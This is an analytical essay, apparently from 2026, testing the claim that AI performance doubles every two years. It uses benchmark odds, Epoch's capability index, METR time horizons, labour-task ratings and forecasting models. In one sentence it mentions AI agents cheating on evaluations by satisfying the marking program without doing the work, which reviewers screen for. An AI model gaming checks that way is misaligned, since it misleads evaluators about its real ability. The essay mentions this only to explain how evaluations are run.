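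The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, doubling every 3.2 months (13 × 0.693 / ln(41.3 / 2.5)). If it had doubled every two years, it would have reached only 3.6%. It can't keep doubling this fast, because it would pass 100% in a little over four months. The share of failed projects fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, halving every 18 months. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the pace depends heavily on whether one counts successes or failures.

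It also depends on a single release, Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice that. A calculation that stopped a month earlier, at 21%, would have given a doubling time of 3.9 months.

Still, the practical change is very large. A client who handed over 40 projects could expect one acceptable result in October 2025 and sixteen or seventeen a year later. The index counts a nearly finished project as a failure, so some of this rise may come from agents that were already close and then corrected their last few faults. Clients care whether the finished work is acceptable, but scoring projects this way makes the growth in ability look more sudden than it was.

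### How to join 38 tests

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, so a long record has to combine easy tests with hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a version of item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which starts from a table of scores. The original table had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, so about four-fifths of its cells were empty. The researchers left out any model with scores on three tests or fewer.

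They then gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A computer tries different values of C, D and α until the formula's scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

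The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 73% on an easy test. By the formula, A's capability is one unit above that test's difficulty. Model B takes only a hard test and also scores 73%, so it is one unit above the hard test. A third model takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. It is therefore two units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is two units harder. That makes model B two units more capable than A.

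Shifting or stretching the scale leaves every predicted score unchanged, as in other versions of item response theory with slopes, so the researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. In the original version, they gave a common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Changing only where the scale's zero is set can produce almost any doubling time. The scores of GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) illustrate this.

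| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | 126.2 | 150.0 | 9.7 years |
| Original units | 1.60 | 2.65 | 3.3 years |
| Published index minus 108 | 18.2 | 42.0 | 2.0 years |

Subtracting 108 from every score, as in the bottom row, makes the two-year claim true. This is as legitimate as the published choice, and a different number would just as easily give a doubling every six months.

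The odds on a particular test avoid this problem, because they stay the same however one chooses the zero and the unit. In the original data, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The odds on a test with slope α then double every

ln 2 / (0.55 × α) years

The doubling time is 15 months for WinoGrande, which has a slope of 1. It is five months for a test with a slope of 3 and two years for one with a slope of 0.63. The same steady rise in capability therefore produces a different doubling time on each test, depending on how mixed its questions are. The two-year claim would hold for some tests but not for most others.

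Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off. Epoch AI can combine many kinds of test because it doesn't tie the index to any outside quantity, such as how long a task takes a person, but this makes a ten-point gain hard to interpret.

### Has the index sped up?

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, led the index that summer with 162.5 points. The score's 90% confidence interval, 159.3 to 165.8, spans more than five months of progress at 14 points a year, so the exact order of the leading models is uncertain.

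According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The earlier figure is less reliable, because Epoch AI extended the record back to December 2021 and considers its estimates from before 2023 very uncertain.

A speed-up would count against any claim of a constant doubling time. If the index rises almost twice as fast as before, the odds on each test double in about half the time.

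The first statistical evidence for a speed-up was not strong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a break in April 2024, when progress became 1.95 times as fast. But when the researchers tried their method on synthetic data with no speed-up, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such evidence in four measures. Progress sped up on three of them: the index itself, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a combined mathematics score. On these, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

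Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions, but they have trained them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be limited to that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

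The three measures that sped up are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and all depend largely on mathematics or programming. If developers put more effort into those subjects in 2024, all three would have risen faster even without faster progress in other subjects.

### Leaked answers and uneven skills

Test answers memorised in training distort a doubling time most when scores are low. If a model can solve 5% of a test and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions, it will score 14.5%, which looks like one and a half doublings. For a model that can solve 80%, memorising a tenth of the answers raises the score only to 82%.

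Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review evidence of such leaks in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Models given only a bug's description can name the file that contains it far more often for software in the benchmark than for other software, which suggests memorization. The paper cites an estimate that leaked solutions and weak checks have inflated scores severalfold.

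Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam, have errors in their official answers. A model with perfect knowledge would lose marks on many of these, so its score would level off well below 100% and progress would seem to stop early.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with secret questions, or with new ones every month, to make the answers harder to memorise. But if a new set is easier or harder than the last, the monthly scores don't show a trend in performance. Researchers would have to link the sets using the scores of models that took several of them, as Epoch AI does for its index.

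The index has the faults of the tests it combines and some of its own. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the index uses each model's best score on a test across all the settings that testers tried, such as different amounts of thinking. The best of ten attempts will usually be higher than the best of two, so models tested in more settings have an advantage. The index also measures what AI can do at its best, without adjusting for cost.

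A single number can also hide large differences in skill. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models understand images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Another researcher allowed for a second dimension of ability, which he named "Claudiness", and found that it mostly separated models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

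The overall trend therefore depends on the mix of tests. Splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without changing the questions. The mix also leaves a lot out. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure of 12% for robots' success at real household tasks. An index with as many tests of housework as of mathematics could have risen at a very different pace. Grace warned in 2013 that qualities which are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially if developers use the measurements to guide their work.

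### Right once or right every time

Most tests give a model credit for a question if it answers correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues at Google checked how much this rule matters in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, and they gave it to 18 models.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86%. This change in marking cut the odds of success from about 32 to 1 (97% against 3%) to about 6 to 1, a loss of 2.4 doublings, or nearly five years of progress at McCarthy's two-year pace.

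Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of tries will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Requiring more repetitions would lower the score further, so the consistent score also depends on how many the examiners choose. But anyone who wants to leave a daily task to an AI system needs it to be right every time, and ordinary scores are a poor measure of that.

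Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The ceiling may rise much faster than the floor, but this exam has results from only one date, so nobody can yet use it to calculate a doubling time for the floor.

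## How fast does the length of tasks that AI can complete grow?

The length of task that an AI system can complete has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and calls the length that a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, its time horizon. On software tasks, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every four months if measured from 2023. Both rates are much faster than one doubling every two years. On ordinary office work, the time horizon seems to double even faster, but the odds of success on any given task have taken about two years to double.

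### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result, so people and AI systems can attempt it under much the same conditions.

METR times people on the tasks before it tests AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

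The AI system then makes six attempts at each task. It can use software tools and work through many steps, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it produces. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as satisfying the marking program without doing the work. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour time horizon may need much less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours.

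METR next fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A stronger system has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

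*tdko's shortform* quotes METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are 1 at 137 minutes and 4 at 25 minutes, so the log-odds differ by ln 4 = 1.386. The two lengths are log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings apart. So β = 1.386 / 2.45 = 0.565, and α = 0.565 × log₂ 137 = 4.01.

| Time a person needs | Log-odds | GPT-5's chance of success |
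|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.88 | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.02 | 26% |
| 40 hours | −2.33 | 9% |

These chances are averages over different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a system's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. If GPT-5 fails a task once, it will therefore often fail again on a second try.

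### Seven months, then four

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and used 170 tasks to measure it for 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. They found that it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's doubling times and the yearly growth each implies.

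| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the long trend in the last column still uses those models' old results.

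The change of tasks accounts for part of the faster pace. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the old tasks to 3.5 on the new ones, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 32 months later, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 5.6 months, and 91-fold on the new ones, doubling every 4.9 months. But the doubling time also fell on the old tasks alone, from 196 days to 109, so the new tasks can't be the whole reason.

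Statistical choices also affect the estimates, especially as models approach the limit of the task collection. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed those of older models less.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Growth had not visibly slowed by November 2026, when METR's newest results implied a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

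### Twelve minutes or sixteen hours

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a time horizon of about 4 minutes. If that had doubled every two years, the best model of April 2026, 37 months later, would have had a time horizon of

4 × 2^(37/24) = 11.6 minutes

METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month. That is 240 times as long as 4 minutes, which takes 7.9 doublings. Over 37 months, that is one doubling every 4.7 months. At the two-year pace, AI would not reach 16 hours until around the beginning of 2039.

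The 16-hour figure is very rough. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. A curve fitted mostly to shorter tasks can't show exactly where a very strong model starts to fail.

Even with this uncertainty, the time horizon for these tasks doubled far faster than every two years. GPT-4's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Growth from the top of that interval to the bottom of Mythos Preview's, 8.5 hours, is still a doubling every six months.

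People who follow these measurements closely have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reviewed a forecast from January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours. The interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the number literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

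### A working week

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated by early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

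If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon has grown 600-fold since GPT-4, which means it has doubled every 4.8 months. This comparison is loose because the new tasks differ from the old ones. If the time horizon had doubled every two years, it would have reached 14 minutes by November 2026.

The update also tested judgement, which matters for AI research. AI is already speeding up that research at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

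Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR graded Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it graded models' work "clearly below the bar". These grades are ordinal, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. METR also has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Who timed the long tasks?

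METR had no usable measurement of how long people take on 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used expert estimates for those. Estimates are most common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In the November collection, most of the human times are estimates.

If METR's estimates of how long people need were wrong by the same factor for every task, the doubling time would stay the same, because every time horizon would change by that factor. But an error that grows with the length of the task can change the doubling time. Suppose METR's estimates were right for four-minute tasks but twice the true time for 16-hour ones. Mythos Preview would then have a time horizon of 8 hours, and the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.4 months instead of 4.7. For the doubling time to be two years, the estimates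 for the long tasks would have to be about 80 times the true time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

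ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and METR would have underestimated how long the hard tasks take. The true time horizon would then have grown faster than METR measured, and the two-year claim would fit even worse.

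The measured length of a task also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of it, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Equal multiples, unequal gains

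Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, which affects the start of METR's trend most. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, fitted it to some of the tasks and used it to predict results on the others. The curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. It changed the estimates most for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some estimates outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

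This weakens the comparison between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. Almost three of the 7.9 doublings, from 4 minutes to 30, fall within the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability can multiply the time horizon. Starting instead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, avoids this problem. Its time horizon was 60 minutes, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 times that in 14 months. That is at least four doublings, averaging 3.5 months or less each, so the pace after the flat stretch was faster than the average since GPT-4.

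Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, with a form of item response theory that gives every task the same slope. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability at software tasks better than it measures the task lengths on its axis. If so, a steady doubling on the chart means that the odds of success on any given task also double at regular intervals.

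They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, though that leaves open how well other curves would fit. Apart from the flat stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length up to about 30 hours, but they warn that it may not do so beyond that. If hundred-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than thirty-hour ones, a very small improvement could triple the time horizon.

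### Success four times in five

A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes. Requiring 80% cuts GPT-5's time horizon by a factor of 5.5, from 137 minutes to 25. On the curve fitted above, reaching 99% would mean halving the task length another 5.7 times, to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could distort the result.

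Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes little difference to the doubling time. If β is the same for every model, the 80% time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one, so both grow at the same pace. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days and the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% one, a user who needs 80% success has to wait about 11 months longer for a model that can handle a given task.

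### Beyond software

METR's tasks suit a computer because a program can check each result. In later work on other subjects, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects these horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For understanding videos, it found that the time a task takes a human was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed, so a time horizon has little meaning there.

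Work that passes automated checks can also fall short of what the job requires. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would not have accepted about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test with checked questions. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

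Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 such judgements. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of what workers do, keeping those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 models, and workers with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

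In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced acceptable answers for about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had risen to 70%. The length of task that models could complete at any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than any rate in METR's table. But the failure rate fell slowly, halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

### Why a flat curve doubles quickly

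Both results come from the same data, and METR's formula shows how they fit together. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), so if α rises by g each month, the time horizon doubles every

β / g months

If β is small, long tasks are hardly more difficult than short ones, so the length of tasks that models can complete doubles quickly even when the models improve slowly.

For the labour-market tasks, the rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% raised the odds from 1.5 to 2.33 in about 15 months. The log-odds rose by 0.44, so g, the monthly rise, is about 0.029. Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds fall by only 0.27 when a task is ten times as long, so β, the fall when the length doubles, is 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.081. Dividing β by g gives a doubling time of 2.8 months, close to their estimate. In METR's data, they found that the log-odds fall by 1.08 when a task is ten times as long, four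 times as much. With that steeper fall, the same improvement in the models would have doubled the task length every 11 months.

| | METR's software tasks | Labour-market tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for a task ten times as long | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Success on that task if it was 60% before | 34% | 53% |
| Doubling time if the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33 in 15 months | 11 months | 2.8 months |

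AI's odds of succeeding at a given labour-market task doubled about every 23 months, so the two-year claim is nearly right on this measure. For METR's tasks, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days implies that the odds double every five months using GPT-5's slope, or every nine months using the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated.

Time horizons can give odd results when the success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer. If the labour-market trend of one doubling every 2.7 months continued, the length of task that models complete with 60% success would grow from an hour and a half in mid-2024 to roughly 20,000 years of full-time work by the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues project that success on most of their tasks will reach 88% to 97% by then. That would matter a great deal to employers, but it is much less dramatic than the growth in task length suggests. Mertens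 and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

In about half of the job families studied, including legal work and food preparation, success did not detectably fall as tasks got longer. If β is zero, α/β is undefined and there is no time horizon. The choice of quality standard can also reverse the result. When answers had to be better than an average worker's, rather than just acceptable, the length of task AI could complete doubled faster, every 1.6 months, but the failure rate halved more slowly, every 3.2 to 4.5 years.

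Random errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's, which seems too much. Leaving METR's shortest tasks out of the comparison lowered the slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99. The researchers suspect that the kind of work matters more. A long programming task may fail because of one wrong step, whereas a long report can contain a weak paragraph and still be acceptable.

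In the study, models received all the necessary information in the question and had to answer in at most 700 words, so the tasks left out work that involves opening files, using other software or talking to colleagues.

### Real work inside the AI companies

The writer and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Based on the same models' results in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Naam estimated that their time horizons on METR's tasks would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

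A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that this one was growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's time horizon on real work rose much more slowly than it would have if it had followed METR's extrapolated trend. Four months is short, and the comparison depends on converting one index into another, but it is direct evidence that the pace on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to daily work.

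The time horizons may be low largely because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. In the labour-market study, models succeeded on 70% of 90-minute tasks, yet their 80% time horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google may fall just as slowly, in which case models with a nine-minute 80% time horizon could still complete most tasks of an hour or more.

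Naam also discusses the objection that some of the work people assign is impossible. If 15% of assignments are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks avoid most of this problem, since most of them have been completed by at least one person.

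## How can a steady doubling be told from other curves?

A measure that doubles every two years gains half a doubling each year. In logarithms to base 2, where one unit is one doubling, the two-year claim is therefore a straight line:

log₂ P(t) = a + 0.5 × t

Here P is the measure of performance, t is the time in years and a is the level at the start. The line specifies a rate (0.5 doublings a year) and a shape (a constant slope). These need separate tests because a measure can pass one and fail the other.

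A measure that climbs from 1 to 32 in ten years, in equal steps of 3.1 a year, doubles five times, which averages out to the claimed rate of once every two years. But its first doubling takes four months and its last takes more than five years, so it is not doubling steadily. A measure that doubled every six months would be doubling steadily, but faster than claimed. It would refute McCarthy's "No" only if he meant to deny that performance follows any regular law.

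The claimed rate of 0.5 doublings a year is easy to test against METR's time horizon. METR estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. That is 1.9 doublings a year, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.3, so the claimed rate is far outside the interval. Testing whether the growth is exponential is much harder, because many curves look exponential for a few years.

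### Beer, aircraft and transistors

Researchers have had more chance to test laws of progress for other technologies, which have longer records than AI. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) sorts the usual curves into exponentials, S-curves with an upper limit, and experience curves, in which cost depends on how much of a product the industry has made so far. Experience curves are also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described one for aircraft in 1936.

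Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula only to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. This catches formulas that fit the past well only because they have many adjustable parameters. One formula, which combined time and production, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

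Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but an exponential in time (Moore's law, in a general form) was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did in almost every industry Nagy and colleagues studied. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total production grows as e^(gt), then cost equals total production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

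AI records have the same weakness. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings, while the time horizon grew by 1.9 doublings a year. The results therefore fit a doubling every 196 days about as well as a rule in which the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.8 (1.9 / 2.3). The two rules will give different forecasts only when the growth rate of training compute changes.

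Nagy and colleagues also warned that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short ones.

### Luck that lasts

People often test for exponential growth by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms and checking how closely the points follow it. This assumes that a lucky year leaves no trace, and that the next year returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that luck lasts. If engineers find an unusually good method this year, next year's progress starts from the better level. In their model, a random walk with drift,

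y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. The size of a typical shock is K.

The estimate of μ is the sum of the yearly changes divided by the number of years. The intermediate values cancel out in that sum, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Testing more AI models within the same three years therefore does little to improve the estimate of the long-run rate, unless it makes the first or last value more accurate.

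Even long records leave some doubt about the rate. Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of transistor prices, with μ of −0.50 and K of 0.24. The price halved every 17 months on average, with a usual 95% interval of about 14 to 20 months. In their data, technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically. For one that doubled every two years, K would typically be about 0.28, and nine years of data would give an interval of 1.3 to 4.3 years for the doubling time. So AI performance could follow the two-year claim exactly for nine years, and the record would still not settle the rate.

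The model also shows how far off a forecast is likely to be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The last factor accounts for K being an estimate. With K at 0.28 and ten years of data, a ten-year forecast has a typical error of a factor of 4.2. The forecast would be 32-fold growth, but anything from 8-fold to 135-fold would be unsurprising.

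Farmer and Lafond checked the model with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year. Forecasts based on longer histories were also more accurate, as they should be if each technology's rate is constant. This is fairly good evidence that steady exponential improvement is common. But it applies only to technologies that were improving, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 others whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

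### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

The most direct challenge to METR's exponential came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026. They took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow down. METR had put any inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already happened, on 6 June 2025.

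Ge and colleagues' logistic curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The time horizons are in minutes, so these are typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledged that the comparison isn't fair. The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, and the errors were all measured on the data used for fitting. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that a plateau was plausible too.

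They also mention another way the comparison is unfair. They fitted the logistic curve by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons. If a curve gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 10.8 minutes instead of the measured 5.4, and gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 208 minutes instead of 173, the second error is larger in minutes (35 against 5.4). The first is larger in logarithms, because it is a factor of two and the second is only 20%.

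| | GPT-4, wrong by a factor of 2 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, wrong by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in minutes | 29 | 1,200 |
| Squared error in doublings | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The small error counts about 40 times as much as the large one when both are measured in minutes, but about a fourteenth as much when they are measured in doublings. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and most of the growth before 2024 can have little effect on it. In 2025 the old time horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month, as in the middle of a logistic curve. A fit in logarithms gives the early years equal weight, and over the whole period the logarithms lie close to a straight line.

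Whether to fit a curve to minutes or to their logarithms should depend on how the measurements go wrong. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4's time horizon was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and for GPT-5's it was 68 to 281 minutes. Both intervals extend about a factor of two either way, but GPT-5's is 27 times as wide in minutes. Logarithms suit errors like these, which are similar as ratios. Fitting in minutes treats the newest and least certain figures as if they were as exact as the oldest. If the fitted curve typically misses by only 5 minutes, the fit is suspiciously close, because the newest measurements could themselves be off by an hour or more.

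### When several S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a bend. They suggested that the exponential came from two technologies in succession. Developers first made the underlying language models better by enlarging them, then taught them to reason, and the two gains multiply. (Kurzweil had long argued that one S-curve takes over from another.) To show how this can look exponential, they analysed a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

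f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

They proved that f grows like e^(kx) at first, then keeps growing exponentially but at a falling rate as the curves bend one after another, and ends within a factor of four of its ceiling. A logistic curve grows at a relative rate of about 1 well before its inflection point and about 0 well after it. Relative rates add when curves multiply, so the relative growth rate of f is roughly the number of technologies whose curves have yet to bend. With three technologies, it starts at 3, then drops to 2, 1 and finally 0.

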